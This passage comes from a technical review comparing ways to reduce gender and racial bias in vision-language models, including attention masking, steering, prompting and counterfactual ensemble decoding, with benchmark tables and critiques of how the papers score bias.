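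The published tables for InternVL2 and LLaVA have no such control, but one coincidence suggests the same conclusion. With *α* = 1, InternVL2 scored 87.87% on SBBench's gender questions and 48.51% on its age questions, whether the team switched off gender neurons or age neurons. Either the choice of neurons made no difference, or the same figures ended up in two tables by mistake.

### Giving the picture more weight

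A model can also get a person's gender wrong because it relies on associations between words instead of the image. *ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) gives the example of a female guard whom a model describes as a man. Its method tries to correct such errors by changing the model's attention.

ViD adds a mask *M* to the usual attention formula:

$$\text{Attention} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V$$

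*Q* and *K* determine how relevant tokens are to each other, *V* holds the information they pass on, and *d* is the length of each row of *Q* and *K*. An entry of zero in the mask *M* leaves a connection unchanged, and an entry of minus infinity blocks it. Suppose a word gives 20% of its attention to a face, 20% to the rest of the picture and 60% to earlier words. Blocking the earlier words would raise the shares of the face and the rest of the picture to 50% each.

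Zhao and colleagues tried five patterns of connections and chose the one that lets text use the picture while limiting how much language affects the model's processing of the picture. They set separate strengths for the early, middle and late layers, and the late layers mattered most. The paper doesn't explain how strengths such as 0.1 or 1.0 enter a formula whose mask contains only zero and minus infinity. It also gives a causal argument and proof for the chosen pattern but describes the underlying causal model as a heuristic, so the support for ViD comes from its experiments.

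Those experiments used LLaVA, InstructBLIP and Shikra, three models from 2023. A program looked for gendered words in each answer and checked them against the label. The paper's "bias score" is meant to be the share of correct answers among those that name a gender, so a model could raise its score by not naming a gender in difficult cases. The last column below corrects for this by multiplying the score by the share of answers that name a gender.

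| Model | Photographs | Score | Answers that name a gender | Correct out of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | FACET | 92.7% → 99.3% | 100% → 95% | 93% → 95% |
| LLaVA | COCO | 67.1% → 99.8% | 100% → 91% | 67% → 91% |
| LLaVA | FairFace | 96.6% → 98.0% | 100% → 95% | 97% → 93% |
| InstructBLIP | FACET | 89.0% → 98.1% | 100% → 100% | 89% → 98% |
| InstructBLIP | COCO | 92.5% → 99.9% | 100% → 100% | 93% → 99.9% |
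| InstructBLIP | FairFace | 97.5% → 98.4% | 100% → 100% | 98% → 98% |

The best evidence for ViD comes from InstructBLIP, which improved on all three datasets and always named a gender. LLaVA's gain on COCO is also large after the correction, but LLaVA gave fewer correct answers overall on FairFace. Shikra originally named a gender in only 5% of its answers on FACET and 8% on COCO. ViD raised these shares to 44% and 73%, while Shikra's score fell slightly on FACET and barely changed on COCO.

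The scoring may not be consistent across experiments. In the comparison of five patterns, one pattern scored 0.9994 although only 9 of its 5,000 answers named a gender. Those nine answers alone can't produce that score, since one mistake would give 0.889 and none would give 1. The score in that comparison probably counts answers without a gender as unbiased.

ViD added less than 1% to the running time and mostly preserved other abilities. On POPE, which tests whether models can tell if an object is in a picture, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 82.6% to 83.1%, but the share of objects in the picture that it recognised fell from 82.3% to 75.8%. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell by 0.8 points and Shikra's by 1.9.

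Making a model rely more on the image helps when the image contains the answer, but it can't determine which of two people dressed as doctors is the doctor. ViD and DSO therefore address different problems. Neither team tested its method on the other's task.

### Ignoring gender or failing to see it

The teams define a good answer in conflicting ways. Ratzlaff and colleagues aim to reduce mentions of race or gender, while ViD's score depends on the model naming the right gender. Both approaches can be reasonable, since a person who asks for a story about a photograph may not want the model to dwell on someone's race, but a blind user who asks what a stranger looks like may want to know it.

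Ideally, a steered model should still detect gender but not use it to guess a person's job. The results for GGSS show that a lower bias score can also mean that the model no longer recognises the attribute. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured recognition of occupations but not of gender, so it is unclear whether DSO stops the model from using gender or from recognising it.

DeBiasLens leaves gender detectable. A classifier could predict it from the original image vectors with 95.9% accuracy, from the mixed vectors with 95.2% and from the fully rebuilt ones with 92.7%. That test covers the vision encoder's vectors, and the language model might still describe people differently. The most direct check would be to ask the steered model about a person's appearance at the steering strength that lowered its bias score.

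Some methods avoid deletion. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026), for example, shifts a picture's representation towards other social groups instead of removing the original one.

### Is steering better than fine-tuning?

Nobody has yet thoroughly compared these methods with fine-tuning. Monteiro Paes and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their tests because it doesn't let users adjust the strength of the correction while the model runs. That is true of full fine-tuning, but a developer can scale a LoRA correction as easily as a steering vector.

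DSO is also closer to fine-tuning than the word "frozen" suggests. A normalisation layer typically multiplies a standardised vector *x̂* by learned weights *g*, and some versions add a learned shift *c*. With steering, its output becomes

$$(1+\lambda a)\odot(g\odot\hat{x}+c)+\lambda b = \big[(1+\lambda a)\odot g\big]\odot\hat{x} + \big[(1+\lambda a)\odot c+\lambda b\big]$$

The edit is another normalisation layer, with new weights and a new shift. For any fixed strength, a developer could write it into the model permanently. A fair test would be to train a small LoRA adapter on the same 600 examples with the same reward, then compare how much accuracy each method loses at the same level of bias.

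An and colleagues do include a partial comparison, using the methods from the 22-model audit. They combine bias reduction and lost capability into one score, where higher is better. DeBiasLens scored 1.54 at its main setting, pruning 5% of the network scored 1.53, LoRA 1.30 and full fine-tuning 1.29. These scores depend on how much weight the formula gives to each goal. Training DeBiasLens's autoencoder took 1.42 GPU-hours, compared with 0.32 for LoRA, although the autoencoder has far fewer trained parameters (17 million against 302 million).

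All of these methods need access to a model's internal activity. Anyone can apply them to an open-weight model, but customers who use GPT or Gemini through an online service cannot. The company that runs the service could apply steering itself and let customers adjust its strength.

### Internal bias and the answers people see

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, found that bias inside a model can point in the opposite direction from bias in its answers. Researchers who use steering usually assume the two are similar. The study generated more than 800 pictures of people in 15 occupations, with their faces hidden and their gender impossible to tell, and used them to test two Qwen models as well as LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL2.5.

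When the team asked what the person was doing, the Qwen models and InternVL almost always wrote neutral descriptions. When asked to guess the person's gender, all four models said "male" for 88% to 97% of hairdressers, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. The models also said "male" for most babysitters. A test with only the first question would have found almost no bias in three of the models.

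The team translated each visual token's vector into the space of the model's text vectors and found the 20 nearest words from a list of male and female terms. A token with 14 female and 6 male words scores (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4, so it leans female. Pictures of babysitters often leaned female by this measure even when the model answered "male". Across the layers, male associations strengthened towards the output, while female ones peaked in the middle-to-late layers and then faded. To check the scores, the team trained a classifier on pictures of visibly male and female people. Its predictions for the ambiguous pictures correlated moderately with the word-based scores (*r* = 0.52).

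Contrastive encoders give different results. Ghate, Charlesworth and Diab (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, found an average correlation of 0.83 between bias in the vectors and bias in image and text search. This is less surprising in a model like CLIP, which ranks search results by comparing those same vectors. In a multimodal language model, dozens of later layers can still change the outcome.

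Whether steering helps may therefore depend on which layer is edited. *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"* (2025) likewise reports that fairness is highest in the intermediate layers and fluctuates over the last ten. An edit in the middle layers that removed the female association from a picture of a babysitter could leave the later shift towards "male" unchanged, or even make the final answer more male. Developers can catch this by testing the steered model with forced guesses as well as open descriptions.

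## How far do written instructions and changes to decoding go?

Written instructions are the easiest to try and can be used with any model, including commercial models whose weights are private. But their effects are unpredictable: in tests on multimodal language models, some instructions reduced bias, many did almost nothing and a few made it worse. Changes to decoding, the step that turns a model's probabilities into words, have given more consistent results, but they require access to the model's internals.

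### Telling a model not to discriminate

Sun and colleagues compared their steering method with a sentence added to every question: "do NOT let the person's perceived race, ethnicity, or gender influence your answer". It also told the model to rely only on relevant visual evidence. The table gives bias scores without and with the instruction.

| Model | Multiple choice, by race (divergence × 1,000) | Higher income, by race | Nurse or doctor, gender gap |
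|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 25.75 → 18.88 | 0.243 → 0.281 | 0.425 → 0.425 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 14.65 → 14.29 | 0.368 → 0.299 | 0.400 → 0.450 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 8.70 → 16.06 | 0 → 0 | 0.600 → 0.350 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 26.87 → 9.04 | 0 → 0 | 0.625 → 0.575 |

The same one-sentence instruction cut the Mistral model's multiple-choice bias by 66% and raised the Vicuna model's by 85%. The two models have a similar design but different language models, so the language model probably strongly influences the instruction's effect. Only the Mistral model improved on every test where it had shown bias. Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, because the pictures show only eight people per occupation.

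Results from older models are just as uneven. Howard and colleagues tried five instructions on their five open models, using pictures that varied body type and gender. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, 10% of picture sets had a toxicity gap of at least 0.39, and one instruction lowered that threshold to 0.18. In the much smaller LLaVA-Gemma, the threshold started at 0.30, and all five instructions raised it by 0.03 to 0.09. The best instruction also differed between models. The team suggests that small models may struggle to follow several instructions at once.

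Monteiro Paes and colleagues used a system prompt that told each model it was an unbiased person who does not discriminate, rather than giving it a rule to follow. The first two columns of results give bias for each occupation, and the last gives the overall gap, which is positive when answers lean towards stereotypes.

| Model | Bias, "Who is the doctor?" | Bias, "Who should I hire?" | Overall gap in hiring |
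|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.7% → 32.8% | 31.2% → 31.9% | 10.3% → 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.8% → 24.5% | 23.9% → 26.9% | 9.0% → 3.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.9% → 27.0% | 28.8% → 31.8% | 13.5% → 4.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.5% → 27.3% | 36.7% → 41.1% | 0.8% → −5.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 30.2% → 39.2% | 19.7% → 11.5% | 7.1% → 5.3% |

When the models had to identify an occupation, the role instruction made no measurable difference to the bias of four of them but raised Llama's by nine points. It raised Llama's bias by about as much on a second set of pictures, from 30.4% to 39.9%. In the hiring task, Llama became less biased and the other four became slightly more biased. The instruction also lowered Llama's accuracy from 94.8% to 87.2% on pairs where only one person had the job in question.

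The same role prompt did lower bias in all three text-only models that the team tested, for example from 60.4% to 50.7% in Qwen2.5-3B, although accuracy fell by 2.5 to 7.5 points. A developer who tested an instruction only on text could therefore expect a benefit that doesn't appear with pictures.

Instructions have done better when a single answer can show whether the model followed them. In the audit of captions about disabled people, an instruction removed most of the speculation. A model can avoid speculating in each caption separately, but its choices between a man and a woman can only be balanced across many answers.

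### Why an instruction can raise bias

The role prompt may so often have had no effect because Monteiro Paes and colleagues required the model to name one candidate. If a man and a woman both look like doctors, a model that followed the instruction perfectly would still have to pick one of them, and "do not discriminate" gives it no basis for choosing. An instruction to name everyone who fits the description would address the problem more directly, but the experiment didn't include one.

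Overcorrection could explain the hiring results. In the four models whose bias rose, the overall gap moved in the counter-stereotyped direction. If a model already picks the woman in most pairs of engineers, an instruction that makes it pick women more often increases the imbalance in that job, even though it lowers the overall gap.

Llama's increase on the identification task needs a different explanation, because its answers became more stereotyped. The content of the instruction may not have mattered much, since an unrelated intervention in the same study had almost the same effect. This was contrastive activation addition, a steering method that adds no words to the prompt. On identification, Llama showed 37.2% bias and 87.9% accuracy with steering, compared with 39.2% and 87.2% with the instruction. On hiring, it showed 12.2% bias and 87.9% accuracy with steering, compared with 11.5%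 and 86.5% with the instruction. Llama may therefore react this way to many kinds of disturbance. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length as the instruction would be a simple test.

The instruction may also draw attention to what it forbids, since words such as "race" and "gender" become part of the context for every token of the answer. This is conjecture, because none of these experiments measured whether the instruction changed the model's attention to such words or to people's faces.

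Instructions can also worsen answers that have nothing to do with bias, as the drop in MMBench scores in the five-method experiment showed. As with an adapter, an application could limit this damage by using the instruction only for questions about people.

### Asking for reasoning first

Wu and colleagues tried to make models base their answers on visible details by having them first answer a few automatically generated questions about the photograph. The main question then asked whether the person in the photograph had a named occupation, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as options. The correct answer was always "yes", and each figure below is the share of "yes" answers.

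| Model | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.6% → 87.3% | 69.7% → 80.1% | 10.9 → 7.2 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.6% → 84.1% | 77.5% → 79.5% | 5.1 → 4.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.0% → 91.2% | 91.2% → 89.7% | 2.8 → 1.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 82.2% → 95.5% | 74.1% → 93.6% | 8.1 → 1.9 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 91.8% → 87.1% | 89.9% → 83.7% | 1.9 → 3.3 |
| ShareGPT4V-13B | 77.7% → 84.9% | 70.9% → 84.3% | 6.8 → 0.7 |
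| MiniCPM-V-8B | 85.6% → 89.3% | 83.3% → 85.9% | 2.3 → 3.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 83.9% → 92.2% | 80.7% → 89.5% | 3.2 → 2.7 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 90.0% → 91.3% | 82.6% → 87.2% | 7.4 → 4.1 |

The gap narrowed in seven of the nine models, and in six of those seven, accuracy also rose for both men and women. These results are better than those from plain instructions. But a model that answers "yes" more often for any reason will score better on this test, because once nearly all its answers are "yes", the gap can only be small.

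The extra questions made models commit to an answer more often. LLaVA-1.6-34B answered "unknown" for 831 of the 5,481 photographs before the extra questions and for only 45 after them. Many of the answers that changed became correct, but wrong "no" answers also rose from 103 to 427. In Gemini 1.5 Pro, "unknown" answers fell from 798 to 323 and "no" answers rose from 240 to 623.

This habit would be harmful on questions such as "Is this person honest?", where "unknown" is the right answer. The experiment supports asking for visual details when the picture contains the answer, but it doesn't show whether reasoning reduces stereotyping when the picture lacks the answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024. Current commercial models often reason before answering without being asked, so the extra questions may change their answers less.

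The order of the choice and the reason also matters. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked their models for a choice and then a reason, so the reason could only justify a choice the model had already made. Asking for the reason first would let the description of clothes and tools influence the choice.

### Asking for an explanation or a second answer

*Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* tests two other prompting methods on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL and InternVL2. In the first, the model answers and is then asked to remove any bias from its answer. When the models had to choose between two occupations for the person in a picture, the revised answers were more biased than the originals for LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2 but slightly less biased for Qwen3-VL. On questions about race, revision reduced bias by only 1.5% on average. It also increased the time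 per question from 5.5 to 10.2 seconds.

In the second method, the model identifies possible biases in the answer options before choosing one. This reduced occupational gender bias in all three models, by 41%, 53% and 12%, but LLaVA's accuracy on MMBench fell from 62.9% to 48.8%.

One of the paper's examples shows that a lower bias score can hide a worse answer. LLaVA gave "legal secretary" a probability of 93.7% for a picture of a legal secretary and 77.3% for a version with the person's gender changed, a gap of 16.4 points. Prompting LLaVA to consider possible biases lowered the probabilities to 15.7% and 6.0%. The gap narrowed to 9.7 points because LLaVA now gave the wrong answer, "lawyer", for both pictures.

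### What customers of closed models can do

A customer who uses a commercial model through an online service can change only the prompt, the answer format and the number of questions. Changing the format may be the most useful. An application can include "cannot tell" among the options, let the model name several people, and ask the model for visible evidence before it draws a conclusion. The problems above suggest these changes, but they need testing on the particular model and task.

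Customers can also check for bias without access to the model's internals. They could ask the same question about a photograph and a copy with an edited face, and send the case to a person when the answers differ. This requires at least one more question and an image edit, and it misses the same kinds of bias as other counterfactual tests.

The minimum test of an instruction is to run the model with and without it on paired pictures from the intended use and on some questions that have clear answers. The customer should repeat the test whenever the provider updates the model, because the same instruction can have opposite effects in two versions of LLaVA.

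### Self-Debias

Schick, Udupa and Schütze introduced Self-Debias for text models in 2021. The method runs the model on the normal prompt and on the same prompt with a prefix that encourages bias. If a word is much more likely after the prefix, the method lowers its probability in the normal answer. For example, if "bossy" had a probability of 4% after the normal prompt and 20% after the biased one, while "experienced" had 10% after both, Self-Debias would suppress only "bossy".

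This works only if the prefix brings out the same bias that affects the normal answer. A prefix that encourages crude insults might not reveal a tendency to call men doctors and women nurses. When the models had to choose between two occupations, Self-Debias left LLaVA's bias unchanged at about 23% and lowered InternVL2's from 16.2% to 13.6%. It did better on written descriptions from LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, where it reduced the difference in stereotyped words between men and women by 17% and 18%. It also took more than twice as long as normal decoding.

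### Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding, step by step

Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding (CED), published in August 2026, replaces the biased prompt with alternative versions of the person. For a picture of a woman, for example, it estimates what the model would write if she were a man, without generating a new picture, and combines that prediction with the one for the original picture.

1. **Learn the group directions.** The team runs 1,000 photographs of each group through the model. At each layer of the vision encoder and projector, a logistic regression learns to separate two groups, and its weights give a direction *d*. Race has four groups here, so it needs a direction for each of the six pairs.
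2. **Create the counterfactual representation.** For a new picture, the classifiers guess the person's group. CED then moves the image's internal vector *h* away from that group:

$$\hat{h} = h - \alpha\, s\, \sigma\, d$$

Here *s* is the classifier's estimate of the group, *σ* is the typical spread of the vectors at that layer, and *α* sets the strength.

3. **Find the layer where the predictions differ most.** The language model processes both versions. CED turns the internal vectors at several middle and late layers into next-token probabilities and measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two versions. It uses the layer with the largest divergence and ignores the layers after it.
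4. **Combine the predictions.** Let *z* be a token's raw score at that layer and *p* its probability, with hats for the counterfactual version. The combined score for token *y* is

$$w_y z_y + \hat{w}_y \hat{z}_y, \qquad w_y = \frac{e^{-\gamma u_y}}{e^{-\gamma u_y} + e^{-\gamma \hat{u}_y}}, \qquad u_y = -p_y \ln p_y$$

The two weights add up to 1. CED treats *u* as uncertainty and gives more weight to the version with the lower value.

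5. **Remove implausible tokens.** CED discards any token whose probability in the original version is less than a tenth of the most likely token's. It repeats steps 3 to 5 for every token of the answer.

The next table shows the calculation for a single token, using invented probabilities. The picture shows a woman in a hospital, "doctor" and "nurse" are the only possible words, *γ* is 1, and the raw scores are the logarithms of the probabilities.

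| | Doctor | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Original version (woman) | 30% | 70% |
| Counterfactual version (man) | 80% | 20% |
| Weight of the original version | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Combined prediction | 57% | 43% |

If the picture showed a man and the counterfactual were a woman, with exactly the same predictions for each, the two rows would swap places and the result would again be 57% and 43%. The gap between the woman and the man would shrink from 50 points to zero. However, the 57% only combines two biased predictions and doesn't estimate how likely the person is to be a doctor.

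The confidence weights have very little effect. Equal weights would also give 57% in this example. Because −*p* ln *p* is never above 0.37, the weights stay between 0.41 and 0.59 when *γ* is 1. −*p* ln *p* is also an odd measure of confidence, since it is low both for a token with a probability near zero and for one near 100%. In the team's tests on LLaVA, raising *γ* from 0.25 to 4 changed the bias score only from 7.86% to 7.99%, and the setting closest to a plain average gave the best result.

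The filter in step 5 also helps keep the counterfactual from making the model misstate a person's gender. If the original version gives "woman" 98% and "man" 1%, the filter removes "man". But if the original gives "nurse" 95% and "doctor" 5%, it removes "doctor" too, so in free text CED can't correct a word choice when the bias is most extreme.

### What CED achieved

The team used three benchmarks, including GenderBias-VL, in which models identify the occupation of a person in a generated picture. The team tested the ten pairs of occupations with the most bias. The table gives the bias on GenderBias-VL, the average change in MMBench accuracy across the three models, and the time LLaVA took to write 128 tokens. Visual projection removes a gender direction from the model's internal vectors for the image.

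| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen3-VL | InternVL2 | MMBench | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.2% | 15.7% | 16.2% | | 5.5 s |
| Second answer | 24.4% | 13.8% | 18.9% | −0.1 points | 10.2 s |
| Explanation first | 13.6% | 7.4% | 14.2% | −8.8 points | not reported |
| Visual projection | 22.4% | 15.5% | 16.0% | −0.3 points | 6.1 s |
| Self-Debias | 23.3% | 14.8% | 13.6% | −2.6 points | 12.1 s |
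| CED | 7.9% | 4.1% | 9.1% | −0.9 points | 7.8 s |

CED reduced bias by 61% on average and beat every other method on all three models. Accuracy on the occupation questions rose in LLaVA and InternVL2 but fell by 1.7 points in Qwen3-VL. On the 150 MMMU questions, the scores changed by +3.3, +1.3 and −0.7 points. The largest change is only five answers.

ModSCAN tests which face a model picks as the best match for an occupation, a description or a character trait. Its score is the average distance between each racial group's share of the choices and an equal share. LLaVA originally matched "terrorist" to Black faces 39% of the time and to white faces 12% of the time. With CED, each of the four groups was chosen between 21% and 29% of the time, and the score for that word fell from 9.6 to 2.1. The choices are now more even, but a fair model should decline to match any face to that word.

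VisBias tests descriptions of 700 real photographs of people in seven occupations. CED reduced the gender difference in stereotyped words by 38% and the difference in positive sentiment by 66%, but the original sentiment differences were small, at 1.7 to 2.4 points.

These percentages agree with the detailed results, but the abstract's claim that CED reduces bias "by up to 47.97%" does not. That figure is the average of nine ModSCAN results, the largest of which is 63%.

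The comparison is somewhat tilted in CED's favour because the team tuned its strength separately for each model and dataset, while the other methods ran with their original settings. The team used a tenth of the data for tuning and left it out of the results. Tuning doesn't explain the whole advantage, since CED still beat the other methods on LLaVA at every strength from 1 to 9. Bias fell by 2.6 points between strengths 1 and 3, then rose by 2.8 points by strength 9, possibly because the counterfactual version began to dominate.

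Most of the benefit seems to come from combining the two versions. Combining them at LLaVA's last layer, without searching for the best layer, reduced bias from 23.2% to 11.1%, about four-fifths of the full reduction. Choosing the best layer lowered it to 7.9%. A useful control would be to read the answer from that same earlier layer without a counterfactual, because leaving out the final layers could itself change the bias.

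CED may also change details that have nothing to do with gender. In an example from VisBias, LLaVA described a female CEO as an "attractive subject" with long dark hair, wearing a brown jacket and white shirt. With CED, it called her look professional and described a pink and white outfit and a ponytail. The stereotyped word disappeared, but the two descriptions give different colours for her clothes, so at least one is wrong. The benchmark's bias scores are based on word counts and sentiment, so they would not detect such a mistake.

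### Where the method runs into difficulty

CED has to process the original and every counterfactual version for each token. Gender requires two versions and race four, while covering every combination of gender and race would require eight. The 42% increase in running time is for gender alone, and it is well below 100%, perhaps because a GPU can process two versions in parallel. Running time should rise further as the number of groups grows.

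The method also depends on a classifier's guess about the person's gender or race. If the classifier mistakes a woman for a man, CED pushes the picture further towards "female" and combines two female versions. Such errors are most likely for people whose appearance is unusual for their group, who may already get worse answers. The benchmarks don't measure how often these errors happen or how they affect the answer. The classifier also sorts everyone into two genders and four races, including people who fit none of those categories.

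Pictures of several people are harder still, because CED moves the whole image away from one group, and a photograph of a man and a woman has no single gender to reverse. Pushing the whole picture towards "female" makes the model compare the original pair with something closer to two women. To balance the answer to "Who is the doctor?", CED would have to identify which visual tokens belong to each person, then move the man's in one direction and the woman's in the other.
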